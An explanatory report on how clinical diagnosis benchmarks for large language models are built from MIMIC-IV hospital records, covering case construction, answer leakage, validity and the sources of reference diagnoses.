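# Benchmarks for clinical diagnosis by large language models, and how their cases are built from medical records

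## Medical records, diagnosis and what a test score is meant to show

A benchmark for clinical diagnosis is a fixed set of patient cases with recorded diagnoses. Researchers give each case to a large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to write replies, and ask it to name the patient's disease. They then report how often its answer agrees with the recorded diagnosis. Many newer benchmarks take their cases from hospital records or from case reports that doctors have published in journals.

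A model's percentage score depends on its diagnostic skill and on how somebody turned a real patient's file into a test case: what they left in, what they cut, and whose diagnosis they used as the correct answer. Separating these influences requires some knowledge of how hospitals reach a diagnosis and what they record along the way.

### How doctors reach a diagnosis

A patient comes in with a complaint, such as chest pain or three days of fever. A doctor takes a history (the current problem, past illnesses, family illnesses, medicines and living circumstances), examines the patient, orders tests and may call in a specialist. *Improving Diagnosis in Health Care* (2015), a report by a committee of medical experts for the US National Academies, describes this process as a loop in which the doctor gathers information, interprets it, forms a working diagnosis and judges whether the information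 is sufficient. If it isn't, the doctor repeats the loop, and the steps can come in almost any order.

Early on, the working diagnosis is usually a list of conditions that could explain the findings, ranked by how likely they are. Doctors call this the differential diagnosis. *Information theory and diagnostic reasoning in primary care* treats the list as a probability distribution that changes with every answer, finding and test result. Suppose a patient with sudden chest pain starts at 30% for a heart attack and 10% for a clot in the lung, with the rest spread over reflux, muscle strain and rarer conditions. A normal blood test for heart damage is unlikely after a heart attack and quite likely otherwise. The doctor in effect multiplies each condition's probability by the chance of a normal result if the patient has that condition, then rescales the list to add up to 100% again. The probability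 of a heart attack falls, and the other probabilities rise a little.

Once one or two possible diagnoses remain, the doctor checks whether the leading one accounts for all the findings, fits the patient's risk factors and is enough by itself. The committee quotes the physician Jerome Kassirer, who held that absolute certainty is unattainable and that the task is to reduce doubt enough to choose a treatment well. Treatment often starts before the diagnosis is firm. The patient's response then adds evidence, but it is weak evidence because people also get better for other reasons.

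A diagnosis can take minutes or months, and a disease that will affect several organs may begin with symptoms from only one. The most sensible diagnosis for a patient can therefore change between the first day and the fifth. The final diagnosis is the team's best explanation at the end, and it rests on information that nobody had at the start.

### What the record keeps

A hospital stores a patient's notes, test results, orders and codes in an electronic health record ("the record"). The US federal rule, *42 CFR 482.24* in the Electronic Code of Federal Regulations, requires the record to contain at least orders, nursing notes, laboratory and radiology reports, vital signs, a discharge summary and a final diagnosis. An earlier part of the rule, reprinted in the North Dakota Courts' *Federal definitions of designated medical records*, also requires an admitting diagnosis, and a history and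 physical examination that must be in the record within 24 hours of admission. The record should therefore include one account from the first day, before the outcome was known, and another from the last.

Doctors write the discharge summary at the end of a hospital stay, when they usually know the diagnosis. It includes the history of present illness, the part of a clinical note that describes how the current complaint began and developed.

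After doctors sign their notes, trained coders read them and assign codes from the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), largely for billing and statistics. The American coding rules, the CDC's *ICD-10-CM Official Guidelines for Coding and Reporting*, have separate sections on choosing the principal diagnosis for a hospital stay and on reporting additional diagnoses. An ICD code is therefore a coder's interpretation of a doctor's conclusion, and coders make errors.

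### MIMIC-IV

Few hospitals let outsiders read their records. The main exception is Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, which built the MIMIC-IV database with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The database covers adults who came to the emergency department or an intensive care unit. Version 3.1 (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2024) spans 2008 to 2022 and includes 364,627 patients and 546,028 hospital stays. About 141,000 of the patients were seen only in the emergency department.

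The written notes are released separately. *MIMIC-IV-Note* (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2023) contains 331,794 discharge summaries from 145,915 patients and about 2.3 million radiology reports. It came out in January 2023, a year and a half before the main database added stays from 2020 to 2022, so cases built from its discharge summaries come from earlier years. Another module covers emergency visits from 2011 to 2019. According to Brown University's guide to *MIMIC-IV*, it has 425,087 visits, of which 203,016 led to admission.

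Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues (2023), in *MIMIC-IV, a freely accessible electronic health record dataset*, describe what sits where. Matched to the steps of a diagnosis, it comes out like this:

| Step | Where MIMIC-IV holds it |
|---|---|
| Complaint | Chief complaint section of the discharge summary |
| History | History of present illness and past medical history sections of the discharge summary |
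| Physical examination | Examination section of the discharge summary; bedside measurements for intensive care patients |
| Laboratory tests | A table of laboratory results; a table of cultures, with final readings only |
| Imaging | Radiology reports |
| Orders and treatment | Tables of orders, prescriptions and medicines given |
| Differential and working diagnosis | No document of their own |
| Final diagnosis | Discharge diagnoses section of the discharge summary; a table of billed ICD codes |

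The release contains only two kinds of free-text notes, discharge summaries and radiology reports. The admission note, in which a doctor recorded the first day's history and initial suspicions, is missing, as the second-to-last row shows. This makes diagnosis harder to test, because a benchmark builder must take the history of present illness from the discharge summary, which a doctor wrote knowing the outcome.

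The ICD table lists up to 39 billed diagnoses for each hospital stay, in rough order of importance. Johnson and colleagues warn researchers not to rely on that order, because the billing department has little reason to get it exactly right.

Before release, the builders de-identified all the records by removing the 18 kinds of identifier listed in American privacy law, such as names and locations. In the notes, three underscores replace each identifier. The builders also shifted each patient's dates by a single random offset, so two blood tests taken four hours apart remain four hours apart. The true year is given only as a three-year range.

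They also cut the Social History and Discharge Instructions sections from the discharge summaries, reasoning that these mostly held social and logistical information irrelevant to medical care. That is hard to reconcile with the National Academies' view that social history is part of the clinical history. Doctors use what they know about a patient's smoking, drinking, work and travel to judge which diseases are more or less likely. A model that works from these summaries may therefore have less information than the doctor had.

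Researchers get access to the data after completing a course on research with human participants and signing an agreement not to share it. The MIMIC-IV team directs researchers who share derived datasets to do so under the same terms.

### The four parts of a diagnostic benchmark

A diagnostic benchmark has four parts. The case is the material the model is given. The task is what the model must produce, such as a choice among four options, a single named disease, a ranked list or a decision about the next test. The reference diagnosis is the answer the benchmark's builders treat as correct. The scoring rule determines whether a reply matches the reference and how much credit it gets.

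The same model can score differently depending on where the case ends, which record supplies the correct answer, and how strictly replies are scored. In an invented example, a family brings an 82-year-old woman to the emergency department because she is confused and eating little, though she has no fever. The National Academies note that infections in old people often look like this. On the third day, her doctors diagnose a kidney infection that has spread to the blood. If the case includes only what was known in the emergency department, a careful doctor would list several possible diagnoses without choosing one. If it also includes the urine and blood cultures, it nearly states the answer. The first billing code might be "sepsis" while the discharge summary says "pyelonephritis", the medical name for a kidney infection. A model that replies "urinary tract infection" then fails under a strict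 scoring rule but passes under a lenient one.

### Three questions about validity

Validity is the degree to which a score supports the conclusion drawn from it. Psychologists have long studied it because they test for things, such as depression, that no instrument can measure directly. *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity* (Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues, 2025) applies their theory to medical benchmarks. The classical form of the theory, from the 1950s, distinguishes several kinds of validity. A test has content validity if its items represent the whole field it claims to cover, and criterion validity if its scores predict some outside measure of the same thing. Construct validity, the broadest kind, means that differences in score come from differences in the trait being tested. The psychologist Samuel Messick later argued that all of these are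 evidence on one question, whether people interpret the score correctly. On that view, a test is valid only for a particular interpretation of its scores. The same 90% might be good evidence that a model knows textbook medicine and poor evidence that it could work in an emergency department.

For diagnostic benchmarks, most of this comes down to three plain questions.

A model given a patient's finished file only has to interpret it, which is one part of diagnosis. Doctors also choose what to ask and which tests to order, and they revise their list of possible diagnoses as they go. The file's contents already reflect what the doctors suspected, since they had a reason to order each scan.

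Benchmark builders rely on human judgement for the reference diagnosis, much as a psychologist can check a depression questionnaire against a psychiatrist's diagnosis. If one reference diagnosis in ten is wrong, a diagnostician who is always right scores about 90%, and a model that repeats the doctors' mistakes scores higher.

Benchmark results may not carry over to other patients. MIMIC-IV covers people who were ill enough to come to one Boston hospital's emergency department or intensive care unit, and a family doctor sees very different patients. Alaa and colleagues propose that hospitals check public benchmarks against their own patients and report how well the scores match, which they could do without sharing any records.

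### From exam questions to patient records

For years, the standard way to test medical language models was with exam questions. MedQA, the most popular of these benchmarks, follows the style of the United States Medical Licensing Examination, with each item giving a short clinical vignette, a question and a list of possible answers. Alaa and colleagues surveyed the 100 most cited papers on medical language models from the previous five years and found that 60% relied on benchmarks made from medical exams. These benchmarks are attractive because the answers are clear and a computer can mark them in seconds.

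An exam writer has already done much of the diagnostic work, because the vignette contains what the candidate needs and little else, and the correct answer is among the options. Alaa and colleagues found that real clinical notes mention far more medical concepts than MedQA vignettes do, and that every model they tested did worse as the number of answer options increased.

They also tested directly whether exam success carries over to real cases. For each MedQA question, they took the correct answer, a drug or a diagnosis, and found ten real progress notes in which a doctor had written it under "Assessment and Plan". They then calculated α, the probability that a model is right on a real case given that it was right on the matching exam question. If exam knowledge transferred fully, α would be close to 1. GPT-4 scored 0.71 on MedQA and 0.28 on the real notes, and its α was 0.29, hardly above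 its overall accuracy on the notes. Llama 3 came sixth of seven models on the exam but first on the notes, with an α of 0.56.

The experiment is rough. GPT-4 often gave no answer on the real notes, which lowers its score for reasons that may have little to do with medicine. Two cases with the same final answer can also differ in almost everything else, and the models are now old. Still, the order of the seven models on the exam bears almost no relation to their order on the notes, which is a problem for anyone who wants to choose a clinical model by its exam results.

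Benchmark builders had two reasons to turn to medical records. The MedQA exam no longer separated the best models, and few evaluations used data from real patient care. *Knowledge-Practice Performance Gap in Clinical Large Language Models* (Gong, Bang and colleagues, 2025) cites a MedQA score of 96% for OpenAI's o1-preview, a model from 2024. It also cites a review of 761 evaluation studies, of which only 5% used real patient data.

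Gong and colleagues searched the literature up to August 2025 and found 39 medical benchmarks. They classed 21 as tests of knowledge, 15 as tests of practice and three as hybrids. Leading models scored 84–90% on the knowledge tests and 45–69% on the practice tests. These models date from about 2023 to 2025 and include GPT-4, Claude 3.5 and o3, so the scores are better evidence of the gap in that period than of the gap today.

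The size of the gap is doubtful even for those years. Gong and colleagues put it at 39 to 45 percentage points, the result of subtracting the lowest practice score from both ends of the knowledge range. Subtracting the highest practice score gives 15 to 21 points. In their detailed comparison, they also list GPT-4 at 78.6% on MedQA, which is below their range for knowledge tests. The practice scores also measure different things. The 69.67% is the share of tasks that a model completed in a simulated record system (MedAgentBench), and the 60% is a score for the quality of health conversations (HealthBench). Gong and colleagues report low certainty in comparisons across benchmarks.

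Comparisons within a single study are stronger evidence than comparisons across studies. In one by Johri and colleagues, diagnostic accuracy fell from 82% on written vignettes to 62.7% in multi-turn conversations with a patient, which suggests that models diagnose less accurately when they have to collect the facts themselves.

The lowest practice score, 45.82%, comes from DiagnosisArena, where models must name the disease in 1,113 difficult cases from leading medical journals. Practising physicians averaged 20% on the same cases. The model's score is low in large part because the cases are hard, and it isn't evidence that models do worse in practice than doctors.

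## How a hospital record is turned into a test case

A hospital record is too long and untidy to serve as a test question, and it contains the answer. Benchmark builders therefore choose which patients to include, divide each record into parts and remove whatever reveals the diagnosis. Hager, Jungmann and Rueckert (2024), in *MIMIC-IV-Ext Clinical Decision Making*, did this for 2,400 patients with abdominal pain. Hager, Jungmann and colleagues (2024) give the reasons for each step in the accompanying study, *Evaluation and mitigation of the limitations of large language models*. Several later studies reuse the cases or the rules for preparing them, so these choices now affect many published scores.

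In the main test, the model starts with only the history of present illness. It then requests a physical examination, laboratory test or scan, receives the result, and repeats this process until it gives a diagnosis. A program has to find the right result for each request, so each kind of information needs its own labelled field. Another version of the dataset gives the model the whole case at once.

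Every patient has one of four diseases: appendicitis, cholecystitis (an inflamed gallbladder), diverticulitis (inflamed pouches in the wall of the bowel) or pancreatitis (an inflamed pancreas). Hager and colleagues chose them because abdominal pain accounts for 10% of emergency department visits and because standard tests can distinguish the four.

Take an invented patient, a 24-year-old woman with asthma who comes to the emergency department one night with abdominal pain. Surgeons remove her appendix the next morning, and she goes home two days later. This is what happens to her record:

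| Part of the record | In the hospital's files | In the finished case |
|---|---|---|
| Discharge diagnosis | "1. Acute appendicitis. 2. Asthma." | Appendicitis, as the reference diagnosis, hidden from the model |
| History of present illness | "___ year old with asthma. Pain began around the navel and moved to the lower right. Vomited once. In the ED, white cells high, surgeons came to assess." | Unchanged |
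| Physical examination | "Temperature 37.9. Tender in lower right abdomen. Suspicious for appendicitis." | "Temperature 37.9. Tender in lower right abdomen. Suspicious for ___." |
| White cell count | 14.2 on arrival, 11.5 after surgery, 8.0 on the last day | 14.2 |
| CT scan, findings | "Appendix dilated to 12 mm and full of fluid. No abscess." | Unchanged |
| CT scan, impression | "Acute appendicitis." | Gone |
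| Hospital course | "Surgeons removed the appendix. Good recovery." | Gone |
| Procedures | Removal of the appendix | Kept apart, for checking the model's treatment plan |

De-identification had removed the patient's age from her record before Hager and colleagues started. A doctor would have used her age, because appendicitis is most common in young people and diverticulitis in older ones. Hager and colleagues report that the models did not have the patients' age, sex or race.

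### Selecting patients by disease

Hager and colleagues used MIMIC-IV's table of ICD codes to select hospital stays with a code for one of the four diseases. A code doesn't show why the patient came in, since somebody admitted with a stroke can develop cholecystitis two weeks later. They therefore checked the discharge diagnosis in each discharge summary by hand and kept the patient only if one of the four diseases was listed first. They also excluded patients with more than one of the four. The invented woman would be kept because appendicitis is listed first and her second diagnosis, asthma, isn't one of the four.

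These rules give each case a clear answer, but they remove some of the harder patients. If a gallbladder infection has spread to the blood, the doctor may write "sepsis" first and "cholecystitis" second, and the patient is then excluded. Patients whose gallstones have inflamed both the gallbladder and the pancreas are excluded too. The remaining cases are still complex. In *Thinking Like a Clinician*, Lv, Tu and colleagues (2026) count an average of 7.23 recorded diagnoses per patient in this dataset, though a model has to give only one of them.

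Selecting patients by disease creates a bigger problem. An emergency doctor sees a patient with abdominal pain, which may be due to a kidney stone, constipation, an ectopic pregnancy or a cause that is never identified. The dataset includes no patients with any of these as their main diagnosis. A program that always answers "appendicitis" would be right for 957 of the 2,400 patients, or 39.9%.

Hager and colleagues avoid rewarding this by calculating accuracy for each disease separately. The same program then scores 100% on appendicitis and zero on the other three diseases, an average of 25%. That is a fairer baseline, but it still doesn't show how often a model would diagnose appendicitis in people who have something else entirely. Hager and colleagues acknowledge this problem, warning that measures based on false alarms could mislead because the mix of diseases in their test cases differs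 from the mix among real patients with abdominal pain.

The researchers also knew that the four diseases form a recognisable pattern. When they gave 80 of the cases to four doctors for comparison, they mixed in patients with gastritis, a urinary tract infection, acid reflux and a hernia so that the doctors wouldn't notice the pattern. A model that handles each case with no memory of the others can't notice it either, but a developer can build it into a diagnostic system by adjusting the system until it does well on these 2,400 cases.

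### Dropping histories that name the disease

Next, Hager and colleagues split each discharge summary at its headings and extracted the history of present illness and the physical examination. If the history named the disease, they excluded the patient instead of just deleting the word. They explain that most of these patients had come from another hospital, where doctors had already made the diagnosis. The Boston record therefore lacked the first test results, and there was little left to diagnose.

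The rule probably removes other patients as well. Diverticulitis and pancreatitis often come back, while most people get appendicitis only once. A doctor who takes the history of a second attack will nearly always mention the first, so if Hager and colleagues applied the rule strictly, the dataset has few repeat attacks. This may be one reason it has only 257 patients with diverticulitis.

In *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) applied a rule of this kind to 873 emergency admissions from MIMIC-IV, covering 12 diseases, and kept 548. The rule removed the other 325, more than a third, because their histories disclosed the diagnosis.

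The rule catches the name of the disease but not everything else the doctor knew by then. Of the 546 histories that Bao and colleagues finally used, 164 still contained information about the patient's course in the emergency department. The invented woman's history has the same flaw. Before requesting anything, the model reads that her white cell count was high and that surgeons came to assess her. It therefore starts with a test result it should have had to request and a strong hint that her doctors were considering an operation.

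The filter seems to have removed at least the plain mentions of a diagnosis. *Enhancing Trustworthy Clinical Diagnosis Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a dataset built partly with the same procedure for three of the diseases, including a check for histories that name any of them. Both datasets have the same numbers of patients with appendicitis, cholecystitis and pancreatitis.

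### Keeping the first laboratory results

The laboratory results come from MIMIC-IV's own tables, so they don't depend on what a doctor chose to copy into the discharge summary. Hager and colleagues included every test from the hospital stay. They also included tests from the day before admission that didn't belong to another stay, because blood samples taken before the official start of an admission often matter most for the diagnosis.

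They then kept only the first result of each test, so that the case would show the patient before treatment. For the invented woman, this keeps the white cell count of 14.2, a sign of inflammation, and removes the two lower counts, which show her recovering after surgery.

In her case the loss is useful, since the later counts reflect the treatment. But doctors often diagnose from a change in results. When a patient's first scan is unclear, they may keep the patient overnight and repeat the blood test, and a rising count makes appendicitis more likely. This dataset can't test whether a model would draw that conclusion. Hager and colleagues considered returning the most abnormal result, or returning later results when a model asked again. They decided against both because results from different days could point to different diagnoses, and because language models then reasoned poorly about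 time.

Their rule doesn't fully solve that problem, because the first result of a test dates from whenever a doctor first ordered it. For a white cell count this is usually on arrival, but a doctor may order the first blood culture on the third day, when a patient develops a fever after surgery. Both are first results, so both go into the same case. The case can therefore combine results from several points in the patient's care, some of them after treatment had begun.

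A model could fail a case because it used a different name for the right test, so Hager and colleagues wrote a dictionary of synonyms and abbreviations. They kept extending it during early trials until it covered every test the models requested. It also covers panels, so a request for a "complete blood count" returns all the separate values.

For the version that gives the whole case at once, the builders also left out all laboratory tests except those that, according to medical guidelines, help diagnose the four diseases or rule out alternatives. The full dataset has about 58 laboratory results per patient, and deciding which of them matter is part of a doctor's work, some of which the builders have already done in this version.

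### Keeping only the findings of a scan

A radiologist's report usually describes what the scan shows under "findings" and interprets it under "impression" or "conclusion". Hager and colleagues kept only the findings, reasoning that the other sections often contain the diagnosis and would make the task trivial. In the invented woman's CT report, this removes the words "Acute appendicitis" but keeps the description of the dilated appendix.

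It isn't clear that this makes the task much harder. In 791 of the 957 appendicitis cases (82.7%), radiologists had written directly that the appendix was dilated, enlarged or filled with fluid. Diagnosing appendicitis from such a description takes very little medical knowledge. The radiologist had already done the hard part, which was finding the appendix on the scan and seeing that it was abnormal. Hager and colleagues suggest these descriptions as a likely reason why the models they tested did best on appendicitis.

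A model that gets only the findings of a radiology report has less to go on than the doctor had, because the doctor also reads the impression and learns which findings the radiologist thought important. In a long report on an elderly patient, the model has to separate the inflamed gallbladder from the old kidney cyst and the worn spine without that help. Removing the impression therefore makes some cases harder than they were in the hospital, though it still leaves others almost solved.

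The dataset keeps repeat scans, unlike repeat blood tests. If a model requests a second abdominal CT, the program returns the next one chronologically, and the whole-case version includes every abdominal report. The published steps don't include a check for scans that doctors ordered after an operation. A report on such a scan might describe surgical clips or an absent gallbladder, which would reveal what the surgeons had treated.

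### Masking the diagnosis

In a last round of cleaning, Hager and colleagues replaced any remaining mention of the patient's main diagnosis with three underscores, the same mark that already hides names and ages. In the invented woman's examination, "Suspicious for appendicitis" becomes "Suspicious for ___". The mark alone therefore doesn't show whether the missing text is a disease or a surgeon's name.

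Masking has the advantage of keeping patients in the dataset who would otherwise be removed because their records name the disease. But the surrounding words stay too, and they can hint at the diagnosis. A blank after "suspicious for" usually hides a disease rather than a surgeon's name, and if the phrase comes straight after a description of a tender lower right abdomen, the disease is probably appendicitis. The mask also covers only the patient's own disease. If a radiologist wrote that a patient with diverticulitis had no appendicitis, that sentence stays in the record and rules out one of the three wrong answers. Finding out how much these clues help a model takes an experiment, because the number of masked words doesn't measure it.

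Masking the diagnosis can also remove misleading evidence that the real doctors had to overcome. Suppose an early ultrasound had shown "no sign of appendicitis" in a patient who turned out to have it. After masking, the model receives only "no sign of ___".

### Removing incomplete records

Hager and colleagues also removed every patient whose record lacked a physical examination, laboratory tests or an abdominal scan. Requiring an examination was reasonable because the guidelines for all four diseases list it as essential. The invented woman's record includes all three, so she would not be removed.

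Because the dataset requires a scan, it excludes patients whose doctors did few tests, such as a young man with textbook symptoms whose surgeon operates without a scan, or an older patient whose doctor recognises mild diverticulitis from a previous attack. This could raise or lower scores, since excluding patients with an obvious diagnosis makes the dataset harder, but having a scan makes each remaining case easier. A score on this dataset therefore applies only to patients who have already had a fairly full set of tests.

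*Enhancing Trustworthy Clinical Diagnosis Decision-Making in Large Language Models* uses this kind of selection deliberately. It tests models under "clinically complete and internally consistent conditions" on cases built partly with Hager's procedure. It uses a separate group for patients with ambiguous findings, missing information or a wrong first diagnosis.

Even a complete record lacks results for tests that the doctors never ordered. *Uncertainty-Guided Latent Diagnostic Trajectory Learning for Sequential Clinical Diagnosis* (2026) points out that not every patient in Hager's dataset had every test. If a model requests a missing one, such as an ultrasound, the program replies that it isn't available and asks for a different action. Hager and colleagues consider this acceptable because the database holds everything the hospital gathered and should therefore contain enough for a diagnosis.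 That is reasonable, but a model with a different and equally sensible plan will request unavailable tests more often than one that works as the doctors did.

After these steps, 2,400 patients remain: 957 with appendicitis, 648 with cholecystitis, 538 with pancreatitis and 257 with diverticulitis. Their cases contain 138,788 laboratory results from 480 different tests, 4,403 microbiology results and 5,959 radiology reports. The radiology reports include 1,836 on abdominal CT scans, 1,728 on chest X-rays and 1,325 on abdominal ultrasounds.

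### Different fields from the same database

Other researchers have started from MIMIC-IV and made different choices. *MIMIC-IV-Ext Cardiac Disease* (Cao and Zhao, 2025) contains 4,761 records of patients with heart disease. *DiReCT* (Wang, Chang and colleagues, 2024) includes only 511 notes, but physicians marked the reasoning that leads to each diagnosis. *MIMIC-IV-Ext-DiReCT* (Wang, Chang and Qian, 2025) describes the released files.

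| | Hager and colleagues | Cao and Zhao | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diseases | 4 abdominal diseases | 20 heart diseases | 25 categories in 5 specialties |
| Patient's story | History of present illness | Chief complaint, history of present illness | Chief complaint, history of present illness, past illnesses, family history |
| Laboratory results | First result of each test | All results, with a separate file of first results | Those in the note's "pertinent results" section |
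| Imaging | Findings section of radiology reports | Results copied from the discharge summary, plus machine-written ECG reports | Those in the note's "pertinent results" section |
| Minimum evidence | Examination, laboratory tests, abdominal scan | At least two imaging results | Enough to support the diagnosis, with additions by physicians where needed |
| Removing the answer | Drops histories that name the disease, masks other mentions | Excludes records with headings that reveal heart surgery | Physicians or researchers delete it by hand |

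Cao and Zhao selected patients by their ICD codes. They kept results from the whole stay, so their dataset, unlike the blood tests in Hager's, can show a patient getting worse or responding to treatment. Researchers who prefer the patient's state on arrival can use the file of first results.

Cao and Zhao took their imaging results from the text of discharge summaries, where doctors refer to the same test by many names. To find these results, they labelled the test names by hand in 200 randomly chosen summaries and compiled the names into a dictionary of synonyms. A name that doesn't occur in those 200 may go unrecognised in the rest. They also excluded records with headings such as "PRE-CPB" and "POST-CPB", which mean before and after use of a heart-lung machine, because these headings reveal that the patient probably had heart surgery.

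Their description doesn't include a check of the history like Hager's, which matters more for heart failure than for appendicitis. People live with heart failure for years, so a patient who arrives short of breath has often been diagnosed with it already. If the history includes that diagnosis, the model only has to recognise that the disease has got worse.

The records are also spread very unevenly across the 20 diseases. Heart failure (1,420 patients) and acute myocardial infarction, or heart attack (1,398 patients), make up 59% of them. A program that always answered "heart failure" would be right 30% of the time. Four diseases have five patients or fewer, and one of these, a disorder of the tricuspid valve, has a single patient. Averaging over diseases, which worked reasonably well for Hager's four, would give that one patient the same weight as all 1,420 with heart failure.

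The heart patients also have more recorded diagnoses. Lv and colleagues count 14.21 per patient, about twice as many as in the abdominal dataset. When several of these are heart diseases, it can be hard to choose the main one, which may help explain why GPT-4.1-Mini named the main diagnosis for 74% of the heart patients, compared with 89% of the abdominal patients.

### Notes with the reasoning marked

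Each note in DiReCT has a single discharge diagnosis, with no secondary ones. Wang and colleagues left out social history and the review of systems (a head-to-toe checklist of symptoms) because these are often missing from the notes and, in their view, less relevant to the diagnosis. The MIMIC-IV summaries have no social history section.

DiReCT adds a record of how the evidence supports the answer. For each of the 25 disease categories, specialists used medical guidelines to draw a tree that runs from a first suspicion to a final diagnosis. In the tree for heart failure, symptoms such as breathlessness and swollen ankles lead to "suspected heart failure". A raised level of BNP, a hormone that a strained heart releases, makes it "strongly suspected". An abnormal ultrasound of the heart changes the diagnosis to "heart failure", and the share of blood the heart pumps out with each beat then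 determines which of three types it is.

Nine physicians used these trees to annotate the notes. For each step, they highlighted the words in the note that supported it, wrote down why, and linked them to the right point on the tree. Three senior experts checked the result. Each note has 8.5 highlighted observations on average. Researchers can use these to check whether a model reached its diagnosis from the same evidence as the physicians, which neither of the other two datasets allows.

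The trees caused a difficulty, however, because real notes don't always contain all the evidence a guideline requires. For some diseases, such as bacterial pneumonia, Wang and colleagues found few suitable notes, and many of these lacked a key result. In 73 notes, or one in seven, they had the physicians add one made-up but plausible observation. A pneumonia note, for instance, received a line reporting bacteria consistent with *Haemophilus influenzae*. Wang and colleagues admit that this makes the dataset less faithful to the original notes and say they preferred completeness.

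They also measured how the additions affected accuracy. Using the trees without the detailed criteria, GPT-4 Turbo found the right diagnosis for 33% of the 73 original notes and 55% of the amended ones, which each had one added line. With the criteria as well, its accuracy was 26% on the original notes and 59% on the amended ones. The effect across all 511 notes is much smaller. If the overall accuracy of 61% without the criteria includes the amended notes, as it appears to, the additions account for about three points of it.

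The missing lines mean different things depending on why they were missing. Wang and colleagues found that some notes had a heading for a sputum culture with nothing under it, and they suspect that the result was lost on its way into MIMIC-IV. If so, the physicians restored something the hospital's doctors had known. But doctors often treat pneumonia without ever identifying the bacterium. Where that happened, the builders added proof to a diagnosis that the hospital's doctors had made under uncertainty.

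The original versions of these notes may be the more interesting test. Without the detailed criteria, GPT-4 Turbo got 24 of them right, but sometimes for poor reasons, such as taking a cough as evidence of *bacterial* pneumonia. With the criteria, it stopped before reaching a final diagnosis in 13 notes, apparently because they lacked the evidence for one. A careful doctor might well have stopped at the same point, but all 13 count as errors in the accuracy score.

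## Where the correct answer comes from

A model's answer counts as correct if it matches the reference diagnosis. Hager and colleagues took their reference diagnoses from the list in the discharge summary. Other benchmarks use billing codes, emergency department diagnoses, laboratory results, later follow-up or a panel of experts. Different people record this information at different times and for different purposes, so the reference diagnosis for the same patient can vary with the source.

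Take again the invented 82-year-old woman who arrives confused and turns out to have a kidney infection that has spread to her blood:

| Source | Who records it | When | Purpose | Entry for this patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency department diagnosis in MIMIC-IV | Trained coders | After she leaves the emergency department | Billing | Altered mental status |
| Discharge diagnosis text | Her hospital doctors | At the end of the stay | Telling her next doctors what happened | Pyelonephritis |
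| ICD codes for the stay | Trained coders | At or after discharge | Billing and statistics | Sepsis, kidney infection and other conditions treated |
| Laboratory, pathology or follow-up | Laboratory staff, pathologists, later doctors | Hours to weeks later | Guiding treatment | Bacteria in urine and blood |
| Expert consensus | Doctors recruited by the benchmark's builders | Often years later | Building the benchmark | Whatever the panel agrees on |

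None of these entries is a mistake.

### Billing codes

According to MIMIC's *diagnoses_icd* page, the hospital bills for a stay's diagnoses at discharge, using ICD codes. The CDC's coding rules define the principal diagnosis as the condition "established after study" to be chiefly responsible for the admission. The code for the principal diagnosis therefore reflects what the doctors learned over the whole stay.

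The rules also have coders record some uncertain diagnoses as confirmed. If a doctor writes "probable pneumonia" at discharge, the coder records pneumonia. If the diagnosis at discharge is still "either pneumonia or heart failure", the coder records both. A benchmark built on these codes can then mark a model wrong for disagreeing with a diagnosis the doctor only suspected. For outpatients, coders leave out suspected diseases and record the symptom instead.

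A benchmark builder who wants one main diagnosis can't simply take the first billing code. MIMIC's documentation gives the example of sepsis, which has to be listed second, after the infectious agent. The later codes also include conditions that arose during the stay, such as an infection caught on the ward. American hospitals generally mark on the bill whether each condition was present on admission, but MIMIC-IV's table of codes doesn't include that mark.

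Coders also make errors. *Evaluation of the accuracy of diagnostic coding for influenza* compared codes with laboratory tests in seven Australian hospitals. Of 2,759 patients who tested positive, 378 (13.7%) had no influenza code, and 146 of the 2,527 patients with the code had tested negative. Coders did better when the result arrived before discharge. *A narrative review of the impact of the transition to ICD-10* cites a consultancy that checked more than 30,000 Maryland records and recommended changes in 16% of cases. Those records date from the first nine months of a new coding system, when coders were still learning it.

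Neither figure is the error rate for the main diagnosis in a MIMIC-IV benchmark, because influenza is a single disease with a clear test and a recommended change may concern a minor detail.

Even correct codes can lead to unfair scoring. *From Documents to Spans* (2026) points out that the hospital's coders worked from the full chart, while the public release has only some of its documents. Many codes therefore have no supporting evidence in the text available to researchers. A model that reads this text and doesn't name the disease is marked wrong, even though it has made no mistake.

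### Laboratory results, follow-up and expert panels

A laboratory or pathology result is usually the most reliable reference answer. A pathologist who examines a removed appendix can determine whether it was inflamed, whatever the surgeon believed beforehand. But this works only for diseases with a decisive test and for patients who were given that test. MIMIC-IV's free-text notes don't include pathology reports, so benchmark builders have to rely on the findings that doctors copied into the discharge summary.

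Later follow-up covers more diseases but misses some patients. *Identification of diagnostic discrepancies as a quality assurance measure in emergency medicine* followed 1,204 emergency patients, most with abdominal pain, for 14 days. Expert raters found that the later diagnosis differed from the emergency one in 101 patients (8.4%). However, 303 patients went home and had no documented care afterwards, and some of them may have recovered despite a wrong diagnosis. If all 101 discrepancies were among the other 901 patients, the rate in that group was 11.2%.

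Expert panels can judge any case, but they are expensive. In *MedicalBench*, Yang, Lyng and colleagues (2026) used one to check whether discharge summaries support the billed codes. They selected codes that the hospital had assigned but that two language models, GPT-4o-mini and o3, both classified as unrelated to the summary. They mixed these with decoy codes and gave each pair of summary and code to two medically trained annotators. A further review settled disagreements.

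The final set has 823 pairs, and in 352 of them the annotators found support that both models had missed. In one, the quoted passage doesn't mention kidney failure, but the patient's combination of calcium acetate, furosemide and valganciclovir suggested it to the annotators. A code that seems to lack evidence may therefore have evidence that is hard to spot. Yang and colleagues dropped the pairs on which the reviewers couldn't reach a clear decision, so the set provides little information about the most ambiguous records.

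Experts who read the same record often disagree. Researchers measure agreement with kappa, which is 0 when two raters agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. In the Danish study *How Well Do Discharge Diagnoses Identify Hospitalised Patients with Community-Acquired Infections*, a chart review with a well-defined classification of infections reached a kappa of 0.67. A panel's verdict is better than one doctor's opinion, but another panel might decide some cases differently.

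### Discharge diagnoses and label time

Most benchmark builders who work from clinical notes take the correct answer from the diagnosis that the hospital's doctors wrote at discharge. Ackfeld, Guechi and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic Discrepancies Between Emergency Department Assessment and Internal Medicine Discharge Diagnosis*, explain why this diagnosis is often more accurate than the emergency diagnosis. Ward doctors have days instead of hours, so they can phone the family doctor, wait for slow tests, discuss the patient with specialists and see whether a treatment works.

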